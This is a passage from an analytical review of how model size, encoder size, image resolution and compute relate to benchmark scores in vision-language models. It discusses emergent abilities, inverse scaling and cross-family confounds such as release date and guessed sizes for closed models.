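Zhao, Dang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on each question across all the backbone sizes and image sizes in a model series. Of the 19,890 combinations of question and series, 20.0% had an average accuracy above 90%, 49.4% were between 20% and 90%, and 30.7% were below 20%. More compute made little difference for most of the last group. Among those with enough data to check, 85% still had an accuracy below 20% in the quarter of settings that used the most compute.

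Only about 18% of the questions fell into the lowest group for all five series. For many of the others, a different series did better, so the low accuracy doesn't show that nearly a third of the questions are impossible. Scaling also had some effect in the low-accuracy cases. Between the lowest and highest compute settings, the probability the model gave to the correct option rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%. Under a stricter definition, which requires both low accuracy and almost no response to scale, the share of hopeless cases was 8% to 10%.

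The fitted floor e also estimates the error that scaling can't remove. It averaged 0.155 for reasoning tasks and 0.073 for perception tasks, but the median was practically zero for both, so a few difficult sets of questions account for most of the difference. When the team grouped the questions by skill and type of scene, the floor was close to zero for reading text and 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite images. Taken literally, a model with an unlimited backbone and unlimited visual tokens would still get 78% of those aerial and satellite questions wrong, but this extrapolates far beyond any model the team tested.

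The skill a question requires explained about 37% of the variation in these floors, and scene type explained 8%. This ranking is only moderately reliable, since it held in about 82% of random resamples of the images.

### What a smaller backbone loses

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, found that shrinking the language backbone harmed visual abilities more than knowledge or reasoning, even though the encoder handles the image. They trained models with Qwen3 backbones of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, using the same type of encoder and the same training data each time.

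Replacing the largest backbone with the smallest reduced performance by 48% at locating described objects in an image and by 38% on NIGHTS, which tests judgments of how similar images look. Losses were modest on most other tasks, including ScienceQA, which tests scientific knowledge. In general, performance fell more on tasks that depended more on seeing the image.

Such tasks also require some reasoning, so Endo and Yeung-Levy split perception and reasoning into two stages. A vision-language model first described everything in the image that was relevant to the question, and a text-only language model then answered from that description. They could then shrink the backbone in one stage without changing the other.

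Shrinking the first-stage backbone from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in the training data and by 7 points on MMStar, a benchmark outside that data. Shrinking the second-stage model lowered accuracy about as much. The backbone therefore extracts much of the information from an image, even though the encoder processes the image first.

Endo and Yeung-Levy suggest that small backbones struggle because ordinary training requires them to learn many separate ways of extracting visual information. They tried a more uniform method, training the model to always write out the details relevant to the question. According to the project page, *Downscaling Intelligence* (2026), this raised the 0.6-billion-parameter version's score from 77.6 to 82.8 on familiar tasks and from 40.4 to 44.0 on MMStar, compared with training it to write captions. Training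 therefore accounts for some of a small model's weakness, although the improvement doesn't prove their explanation.

Reading text may depend more on the backbone than the very small α that Li, Goyal and colleagues found for such tasks suggests. The project page also reports scores on a multiple-choice version of TextVQA, where a model with a 0.6-billion-parameter backbone scored 71% and one with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone scored 83%. The small α may therefore be specific to the models Li, Goyal and colleagues studied.

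### Diminishing returns from larger encoders

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bigger Encoders Always Better in Vision Large Models?*, combined four encoders with backbones of 7 and 13 billion parameters. These are the losses after training on 10 million images with captions:

| Encoder parameters | Loss, 7B backbone | Loss, 13B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 2.023 | 1.937 |
| 304 million | 1.932 | 1.839 |
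| 632 million | 1.886 | 1.814 |
| 1.01 billion | 1.909 | 1.820 |

Replacing the smallest vision encoder with the next size up adds about 0.2 billion parameters and lowers the loss by 0.09 to 0.10. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter language backbone with the 13-billion-parameter one adds 6 billion parameters and lowers the loss by 0.07 to 0.09. The backbone change adds nearly 30 times as many parameters for about the same improvement.

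Enlarging the encoder soon stopped helping. Going from 632 million parameters to 1.01 billion slightly raised the loss with both backbones. A difference so small could be noise, since adding training data alone sometimes raised the loss by about 0.02. But on another dataset, the largest encoder also did worse than the second largest at all ten data sizes.

In these experiments the team trained only the projector between the frozen encoder and the frozen backbone, so neither part could adapt to the other. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained all the parts together, starting from a pre-trained language model. It tested encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters with backbones of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion.

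Larger backbones steadily lowered the loss, while larger encoders again gave diminishing returns. The team defined the best encoder for each backbone as the smallest one for which doubling its size would lower the loss by less than 1% of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. The best encoder's size increased with the backbone's, following a straight line on logarithmic axes.

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and three backbone sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the result changes the lesson of the 2024 experiments, because an encoder that is large enough for a small backbone may be too small for a large one. Developers who use one encoder for a whole model family may therefore be limiting the performance of its largest models.

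### Sharper images instead of a larger encoder

Developers can also improve an encoder's output without adding parameters. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *When Do We Not Need Larger Vision Models?*, ran a small, frozen encoder on the same image at several sizes:

1. The encoder processes the image at its usual size, 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The software enlarges the image to 448 by 448 pixels and cuts it into four pieces of the usual size.
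3. The same encoder processes each piece.
4. The software joins the four results, shrinks them to the original grid, and attaches them to the results of the first step.

The backbone receives the same number of visual tokens as before, but each token is a longer vector with more information in it.

In a model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, this method outperformed switching to a larger encoder on all three groups of benchmarks, for similar compute. Larger encoders sometimes made the results worse. The comparison was fair to the larger encoders because the smaller one received an enlarged copy of the 224-pixel image instead of a sharper original, so it had no additional information.

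With sharper originals, the gains in seeing detail were large. The team applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and compared it with the ordinary versions:

| Model | V*, attributes | V*, spatial relations | TextVQA | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, several image sizes | 51.3 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 37.7 | 66.2 |
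| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.7 | 55.3 | 61.3 | 36.4 | 67.8 |

All three models pass 576 visual tokens per image to the backbone. On V*, the larger backbone didn't help, while the sharper images helped considerably. On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, the 13-billion-parameter model still scored higher.

Larger encoders did generalise better to hard examples, and in one of nine comparisons outside language models, the smaller encoders couldn't match the largest one at any combination of image sizes.

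### Differences between encoders that size doesn't capture

Encoders can also differ in how well their developers trained them. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares encoders pre-trained with between 1.4 and 9.0 × 10²¹ operations. After each was combined with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and given identical further training, the models with better encoders gave better answers about images.

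The same paper finds that models without an encoder need about three times the compute to match those with one, at every size tested. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that the advantage of a pre-trained encoder shrinks with scale, so the value of having an encoder at all is still in dispute.

How well an encoder suits its backbone matters too. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with each of three small backbones and trained all 210 models with the same recipe. They then looked for a way to predict the models' average benchmark scores without training them.

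The method uses a set of images with captions. For each image, it finds the other images that the encoder represents most similarly, and for each caption, the other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the overlap between the two lists, so it is high when both models group the same examples together.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with the benchmark results, depending on the backbone. A standard test of the encoder alone, which measures how well a simple classifier can use its output, had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59.

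The best encoder for one backbone may therefore be a poor choice for another. For encoders that turn images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, the team also measured how readable text remained when the image was rebuilt from those tokens. The rank correlation between this readability score and benchmark results was 0.36 with Qwen3-1.7B as the backbone and −0.98 with SmolLM2-1.7B. The score doesn't depend on the backbone, so the encoders' benchmark ranking must have changed substantially between two backbones of the same size.

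## Size and benchmark scores within one model family

Premise 4 is that lower loss means higher benchmark scores. It is most likely to hold within a model family, where the models share most of their data and design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that language models trained on the same data to the same loss had similar abilities, even when their architectures varied at random. Tay and colleagues' MLP-Mixer is an exception, since it matched a Transformer's loss but not its scores. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* also found that ability on some tasks didn't always rise as loss fell.

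Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores in two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. They first predict the loss from training compute, then predict the score from the loss. For the second step, the paper uses the loss on the benchmark's own questions, which is more closely related to the ability being tested than the loss on general text.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump in score

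Suppose the total on a receipt is five tokens long, and a benchmark gives credit only if all five are right. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ). The chance of getting all five right is then about e^(−5ℓ), treating the tokens as independent. Here is an invented family in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters:

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
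|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

The loss falls steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 such questions, the smallest model has about an even chance of scoring zero, which would make it appear unable to read receipts at all.

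*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument against claims of emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at some model size. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had to match exactly, scores for longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. Counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed gradual improvement instead. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly better than chance. The paper also looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of text tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

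Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually, and still found that performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold. The 2023 definition of a jump was also strict. For some results, it required the gap between the best and worst scores to be at least 100 times the typical change in score from one model size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

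Some jumps may also be due to chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies of the same model from different random starting values. On some tasks the copies fell into two clusters, one that performed well and one that performed badly, even under a continuous measure of error. A model family normally has only one released model of each size, so a sudden gain between two sizes could partly reflect which cluster each model fell into.

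### The S-shaped curve

Scores also have limits that loss doesn't. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and no model can exceed 100%. The ceiling can be lower still, since some questions stay wrong at almost every size. Plotted against the logarithm of size or compute, accuracy therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = L + (A − L) × σ(aC + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

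C is the logarithm of compute or parameter count, L is the floor, A is the ceiling, and a and b are fitted constants. With a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a = 2, a tenfold increase in size could raise a score from 26% to 34% near the bottom of the curve, from 45% to 80% in the middle, or from 91% to 99% near the top. The same size ratio can therefore produce a large difference in score or one that's hard to measure.

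van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found that curves of this kind fitted text benchmarks well within several families, but the flat bottom makes forecasting difficult. In Delphi, a set of language models trained with increasing amounts of compute, accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) stayed close to zero up to about 10²² operations. The model trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to all the smaller models predicted a score 12 points too low.

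The team made the questions easier by giving hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. Small models then scored above zero, and accuracy rose smoothly with both model size and the amount of help. The team fitted one curve to both, then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would do on the original questions. Across several families and benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Scores in these families therefore depended on scale in a regular way, but small models' scores without hints were often too low to show it.

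### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

In a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong one 5%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 30% and the wrong one 40%. Its loss on the correct option is lower, 1.2 instead of 2.3, but it gets the question wrong.

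In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely various scores on individual questions followed training compute in five families of text models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link further. They found much the same pattern on other benchmarks. Forecasting benchmark scores therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one.

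### How often scores follow a predicted curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 text tasks from an earlier project. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, the score got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden S-shaped jump.

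The 39% counts only the tasks on which extrapolation worked. A task with a sudden jump counts as unpredictable here even though larger models do better on it, so the larger model is probably the better one on more than 39% of the tasks.

The patterns also depended on details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they allow that better measurement might make the curves more reliable.

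Later results are mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if every model gets the same number of training tokens per parameter. Commercial model families seldom meet that condition. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) lists several cases where forecasts based on loss fail. In machine translation, for example, the loss can keep falling while standard measures of translation quality get worse.

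### A visual task on which size usually helps

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) adapted a test that psychologists use with children. The model sees two sample pictures that share a made-up name, each showing, for example, a large shape between two small ones. It then chooses which of two new pictures should get the same name. One keeps the small–large–small pattern but uses new shapes, and the other reuses the original shapes but breaks the pattern.

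Choosing the first is a relational match. Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the results describe a preference, but adults tend towards the relational match and young children towards the familiar objects. Each model answered 729 of these puzzles in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the relational match 50% of the time. These are the results when the models answered directly:

| Family | Relational choices, from smallest to largest model | Correlation with log size |
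|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | E2B 26.3%, E4B 74.3%, 26B 99.7%, 31B 100% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B 50.0%, 2B 47.4%, 4B 77.3%, 9B 89.3%, 27B 85.9% | 0.80 |
| InternVL3 | 1B 50.1%, 2B 49.5%, 8B 28.9%, 14B 54.1%, 38B 100% | 0.58 |

The differences are large, but each correlation rests on only four or five models. A correlation would have to exceed 0.95 for four models or 0.88 for five to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The evidence for size is stronger when the three families are taken together, because all of them show a rise. Minegishi and colleagues also repeated the test with a different relation, the number of objects in the picture. In each family, the larger of two models chose the relational match more often, by 30 to 73 points.

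The correlation between size and relational choices in Gemma 4 depends on which parameters one counts. The 26B MoE has slightly fewer active parameters than E4B has effective ones, yet it made relational choices far more often. Counting active parameters lowers the correlation to about 0.65.

InternVL3's scores fell and then rose as model size increased. The 1B and 2B models scored 50%, so they were probably guessing. The 8B model scored lower because it clearly preferred the familiar objects, even though it had learned something about the pictures and the two smaller models apparently had not.

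How a model is prompted can affect its score as much as its size does. Gemma 4 E2B's score rose from 26.3% to 83.6% when it was asked to reason step by step, above E4B's score when answering directly.

### Comparing models question by question

Inverse scaling occurs when a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same task. *On the Limits of Scale* looks for it in 19 vision-language models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI). Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks and was instructed to answer directly, without written reasoning.

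Going by published accuracies on whole benchmarks, the model with more total parameters scored higher in 409 of 423 comparisons (97%). The comparisons cover 47 pairs of models within the four families, each on nine sets of questions (one benchmark has two parts). The larger model scored lower in 12 comparisons and tied in two. In six of those 12, the larger model was a 30B-A3B, an MoE with only 3 billion active parameters.

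The developers' own figures also contain exceptions. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, accuracy on CountBench, a test of counting objects, falls from 88.4% for the 2B model to 84.9% for the 4B and 80.5% for the 8B.

To see what the averages hide, the team split the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or locating objects, and compared each pair of models on the same questions. For each comparison it did the following:

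1. Count the questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong.
2. Count the questions that the larger model got right and the smaller one got wrong.
3. Subtract the second count from the first to get the smaller model's net advantage.
4. Record a case of inverse scaling if the net advantage is at least 5 and the subtask has at least 20 questions.

In Jigsaw, a subtask of the visual perception benchmark BLINK, the model has to choose which of two images is the missing piece of a picture. Qwen3-VL 4B answered 84.0% of the 150 questions correctly, and the 30B-A3B answered 60.0%. The 4B model was right on 45 questions that the 30B-A3B got wrong, and the reverse was true of 9.

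In all, 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%) met the criteria. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and by at least 5 questions in 47.9%. Cases were most common on BLINK:

| Benchmark | Cases | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 95 | 658 | 14.4% |
| MMT-Bench | 87 | 1,504 | 5.8% |
| MME | 35 | 658 | 5.3% |
| MMBench | 14 | 282 | 5.0% |
| MMMU | 115 | 5,076 | 2.3% |
| AI2D | 9 | 611 | 1.5% |
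| MathVista | 3 | 235 | 1.3% |
| ScienceQA | 17 | 1,410 | 1.2% |

These shares aren't directly comparable, because a net advantage of 5 questions is a gap of 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions but only 0.45 points on one with 1,109.

### When the smaller model is only guessing

Some of the biggest gaps resemble InternVL3's dip on the relational task. In BLINK's Multi-view Reasoning, the model receives two video frames and classifies the camera's movement as left or right. In a rerun of some of the strongest cases, Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B each scored 51.9%, about chance, and the 32B scored 24.1%. Reversing all of the 32B's answers would make about 76% of them correct, so it may well detect the movement better than the smaller models but give the wrong direction.

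The results are similar on Forensic Detection, where the model picks the one real photograph out of four images. InternVL3.5 2B got 23.5% in the rerun, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the 30B-A3B got 2.3%. Reordering the options didn't bring the 30B-A3B above 8%, so a preference for one position can't explain the result.

In these cases, the larger model does score lower, which counts against premise 4, but this doesn't show that the smaller model has an ability the larger one lacks. Jigsaw is better evidence of that because the 4B model scored far above chance. So is a ScienceQA topic on particle motion, where Gemma 3 12B answered 95.1% of 41 questions correctly and the 27B answered 51.2%.

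### How many cases chance would produce

When two equally good models disagree on a question, each is equally likely to be right, so the smaller one can finish ahead by five or more through luck alone. With 9 disagreements, this would happen about 9% of the time, and with 26, about 16%. If a fifth of the 10,434 comparisons were between equally good models with 9 to 26 disagreements, chance alone would produce roughly 190 to 340 such cases. The total of 375 is therefore weak evidence of inverse scaling on its own.

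The team tested each case by calculating how often coin tosses would give the smaller model at least as many of the disagreements as it won. This probability, the p-value, was below 0.05 in 133 of the 375 cases. A net advantage under 5 can never give a p-value that low, so these 133 are also the only such results among all 10,434 comparisons, or 1.3%. If size made no difference at all, chance could produce up to 5%. (In most comparisons the larger model really is better, which leaves less room for such accidents.)

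The team treats these p-values as exploratory because it picked the cases from the same data. It also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results that survive. Correcting over the 375 cases leaves 54 significant results, but this is too lenient because all 375 were selected for favouring the smaller model. Correcting over all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16. With the same test in the opposite direction, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

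Inverse scaling does happen, but clear cases are rare, and the 16 are not all independent. On Forensic Detection, InternVL3.5's 30B-A3B answered 28 to 30 fewer questions correctly than each of four smaller models, and got no question right that any of them missed, so one weakness accounts for four of the 16. Many of the cases that failed this strict test may also be real but involve too few questions to pass it.

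One of the paper's examples of inverse scaling is probably mostly noise. In MMMU's smaller set of questions, InternVL3.5's accuracy on mechanics of materials rises to 62.1% at 38B and falls to 27.6% at 241B-A28B, but only 29 questions cover that subject. MMMU's test set has 364 such questions, and no pair of InternVL3.5 models meets the criteria for inverse scaling on them.

Repetition across families is better evidence. Thirteen subtasks produced cases in at least three of the four families, and Multi-view Reasoning did so in all four. Weaker subtasks can meet this standard fairly easily, since InternVL3.5 alone has 28 pairs of models, any of which could produce a case. For recognising emotions, one of the thirteen, the largest net advantage in any family was only 6.

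### Differences other than size

The study can't isolate the effect of parameter count because training and vision encoders also vary within a family. The encoder isn't the main explanation, though, since both models used the same type in 271 of the 375 cases. In every InternVL3.5 case where the encoders differed, the larger model had the larger encoder.

Excluding mixture-of-experts (MoE) models has a larger effect, leaving 193 cases. If the larger model must instead have at least twice as many active parameters as the smaller one, 239 cases remain, or 2.9% of the comparisons that qualify. The share was 6.1% among the comparisons this rule excludes.

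Smaller models also lead by 5 or more less often when the difference in size is very large. The team compared the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, and the smallest led by that much in only 9 of 666 comparisons. InternVL3.5 1B never did so against the 241B-A28B. Size is therefore a much safer guide for a buyer choosing between the smallest and largest models in a family than for one choosing between neighbouring sizes.

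### What happens when the models reason first

The team also repeated all 375 cases with a prompt asking both models to think step by step. The smaller model's median net advantage fell from 8 to 0. It was still ahead by at least 5 in 96 cases, but the larger model was now ahead by at least 5 in 101.

Reasoning may not explain the whole drop in the smaller models' advantage. The team selected these cases because the smaller model did unusually well, and unusual results tend to shrink when measured again. In the separate rerun of the strongest cases, the net advantage changed by up to 11 questions even though the prompt stayed the same. Part of the drop also came from the smaller models doing worse with the new prompt, which happened in 251 cases.

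The smaller model kept its lead more often in perception cases than in knowledge cases. It did so in 42% of the cases from BLINK, which tests perception, but in only 8% of those from MMMU's test set, which tests knowledge with university-level questions.

### Trends that turn upward again

Inverse scaling doesn't always continue as models grow. *On the Limits of Scale* describes an earlier example from text-only models. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues published a set of tasks on which larger language models did worse. Wei and colleagues then tested a wider range of sizes and found that performance on many of the tasks followed a U-shaped curve, falling at first and then recovering in the largest models.

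The vision-language results look similar. Of the combinations of family and subtask where the team found a case, 87% had accuracy that both rose and fell with size. But with up to eight models and often fewer than 100 questions, random variation would make most curves uneven. InternVL3's results on the relational task are a clearer example, because each model answered 1,458 times. Its share of relational choices fell from 50% at 1B to 29% at 8B, then rose to 100% at 38B. A developer who tested only the three smallest models would have concluded that size weakened the preference.

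## Size and benchmark scores across model families

Within a family, the larger model usually scores higher. But people choosing a model often have to compare models from different families. Several groups have pooled models from many developers to test whether size still predicts scores across families.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) tested models on questions about colour, such as how many objects of a given colour a picture contains. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil et al., 2026) used scanned questions from civil-service exams in Asia and the European Union. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) took its questions from Korean websites where people had posted a photo and asked for help. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen et al., 2026) used questions about short film clips, such as what the person in the blue box is doing while someone else does something different.

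Two older studies, from largely the same group of researchers, adapted tests from psychology. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about gears, pulleys, levers and liquids. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out what a person intends and what a scene looks like from someone else's position.

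The studies report different statistics. A rank correlation is 1 if the larger model always scores higher, 0 if size and score are unrelated, and −1 if the smaller model always scores higher. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted line accounts for, usually with scores plotted against the logarithm of size.

| Study | Year | Models | Size used | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
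| Liang and colleagues | 2025 | 32, of which 30 are open | Whole model; backbone; vision encoder | Colour perception and reasoning | Rank correlation 0.76; 0.74; 0.53 |
| Choi and colleagues | 2026 | 45 | Whole model, in three tiers | Everyday questions in Korean | Mean score 0.085 (up to 4B), 0.146 (8B to 14B), 0.301 (30B or more) |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | 14 open models | Whole model | Civil-service exams | R² = 0.41 |
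| Faure and colleagues | 2026 | 18 open models | Whole model | Who is doing what in a film clip | Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-38B tied; difference 0.00 points (95% interval −1.74 to 1.59) |
| Sun and colleagues | 2024 | 26 | Whole model, including closed models | Mechanical reasoning | R² = 0.29 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | 37 | Whole model, including closed models | Intentions; another person's viewpoint | R² = 0.28; 0.02 with a slight fall |

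Larger models tended to do better in most of these tests, but the strength of the link ranged from fairly strong to none.

### What an R² of 0.3 leaves open

Suppose a group of models has benchmark scores that typically differ from the average by 10 points. If size predicts those scores with an R² of 0.3, a prediction based on size will typically be off by about 8.4 points, because √(1 − 0.3) is about 0.84. Knowing a model's size therefore reduces the typical error by only about a sixth.

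For two models picked at random, the chance that the larger one scores higher is roughly

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r = √R²

If benchmark scores and the logarithm of model size jointly follow a normal distribution, an R² of 0.3 means that the larger of two randomly chosen models has about a 68% chance of scoring higher, compared with 50% by chance.

The chance that the larger of two models scores higher also depends on how much larger it is. In the civil-service exams, Kim and colleagues' fitted line rises by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in size, and a typical model lies about 9 points from the line. For a model twice the size of another, the line predicts a lead of 5 points. But both models can be off the line, so the typical error in that prediction is about 13 points (9 × √2), and the larger model will be ahead only about 65% of the time. With a tenfold difference, it will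 be ahead about 90% of the time.

Because the line uses the logarithm of size, each doubling adds the same 5 points, whether from 2 to 4 billion parameters or from 36 to 72 billion. An extra 2 billion parameters should therefore add 5 points to the score of a 2-billion-parameter model but barely change that of a 36-billion-parameter model.

A few unusual models can change R² a lot. In the same study, six of the 14 open models scored below 23.7%, the score expected from guessing. The scoring program marked answers wrong if they weren't in the required format, so these models probably often failed to give a valid answer. Without those six, R² rises to about 0.88. That figure overstates how well size predicts scores, because it excludes models based on their scores and leaves only eight, from four families. Still, most of the scatter came from the six excluded models, and the larger ones among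 them didn't do much better than the smaller ones. Llama 3.2 11B scored 12.8%, half as much as Qwen2-VL-2B.

### How pooling can hide the effect of size

Here is an invented example with three families, each of which has three sizes:

| Family | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, released in 2026 | 50 | 55 | 60 | | |
| B, released in 2025 | | 45 | 50 | 55 | |
| C, released in 2024 | | | 40 | 45 | 50 |

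Within each family, each step up in size adds 5 points to the score. But the average score at every size is 50, so a line fitted to all nine models would have an R² of zero. The newer families are smaller but score higher for other reasons, which cancels out the effect of size when the models are pooled.

The film-clip results are a real case of nearly the same thing. Six of the families that Faure and colleagues tested have more than one size, and in all six the score rises with each increase in size, though sometimes by very little. Yet a line through the 18 open models has an R² of only about 0.05. Among the 15 models in those six families, family alone accounts for about 92% of the variation in scores. (Dividing 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36%.)

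These are some of the scores:

| Family | Year | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 4B: 63.6% | 27B: 68.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | E4B: 49.2% | 31B: 62.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 2025 | 4B: 54.7% | 38B: 63.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 4B: 27.7% | 27B: 33.5% |
| LLaVA-Video | 2024 | 7B: 40.6% | 32B: 43.8% |

The tie between Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-38B holds up when the benchmark's videos are resampled. The models answered 6,701 questions about clips from 64 videos. When the team repeated the comparison on 10,000 random resamples of those videos, the scores differed by less than 2 points in 95% of them. However, the tie depends on how the benchmark combines its five skills, some of which have ten times as many questions as others. If each skill counts equally, the 38B model leads by 1.75 points, with an interval of −0.85 to 4.36, so it may be slightly better.

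### Release date as a hidden cause

Developers improve their data and methods from year to year, so a newer model often does better than an older one of the same size. Pooling models of different ages therefore makes size look less important than it is if the newest models are small, as in the invented example, and more important than it is if the newest models are the largest.

Gemma 4 E4B scored 15.7 points higher on the film clips than Gemma 3 27B, a model from the same developer with more than three times as many parameters. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' full results, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 28.0% and the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 20.6%.

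Release date doesn't fully explain the scores. InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 both came out in 2025, but the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 21 points. Faure and colleagues point out that training data and the way models process video also changed between generations, so their comparison can't isolate a single cause.

### Guessed sizes for closed models

Studies that include closed models have to guess their sizes, as Guo and colleagues did for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues placed GPT-4o and GPT-4V among the largest models in their plot. A strong closed model placed at the large end of a plot makes the fitted line steeper, so a wrong guess about its size can create or exaggerate a correlation.

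*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models on literary and linguistic analysis, reported that larger models gave significantly fewer answers that earned no credit, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 17 models. Three of the models were closed, and their sizes were estimates. Without those three models, none of the correlations between size and answer quality was statistically significant. Removing them also made the sample smaller, which makes a real correlation harder to detect, so this result doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong.

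Choi and colleagues' averages for small, medium and large models probably depend on closed models too. The small and medium averages are too low to include the Qwen3-VL family. Without that family, the open models with at least 30 billion parameters average about 0.21 in the paper's full results, far below the 0.301 reported for the large tier. Counting closed models as large would explain the difference.

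Across all the open models, with closed models excluded, the three tiers average roughly 0.12, 0.18 and 0.29. Larger models still score higher, but the large tier's average is a little over twice the small tier's, rather than three and a half times.

### Too few families and too narrow a range

A significance test treats each model as independent evidence, but models in the same family share data and methods. Of the 30 open models in the colour study, 12 belong to InternVL2 or InternVL2.5. If their developer had unusually good data or methods, that would affect all 12 results. The effective sample size is therefore closer to seven, the number of families, than to 30.

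Choi and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.297 to 0.305 for the average score of large models. The interval is so narrow that they almost certainly treated every answer as an independent observation, and it is little use for predicting how another large model would score. InternVL3.5-38B and Skywork-R1V3-38B have the same listed size, but they scored 0.18 and 0.28 on the same test.

A correlation also depends on the range of sizes. In the colour study, the rank correlation is 0.76 across the full range of 0.5 to 78 billion parameters, but only about 0.19 among the nine open models with more than 30 billion.

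The same problem affects the correlation of 0.53 for vision encoders. Most of the models use an encoder with 300 to 400 million parameters, so there are few sizes to compare. Liang and colleagues warn against concluding from this that encoder size doesn't matter.

### How large the difference in size must be

The colour study's published scores make it possible to check how often the larger of two models was better. These figures use the overall score for perception and reasoning and the sizes in the models' names. They cover only pairs from different families:

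| How many times larger the larger model is | Pairs | Larger model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| 2 to just under 10 | 190 | 157 (83%) |
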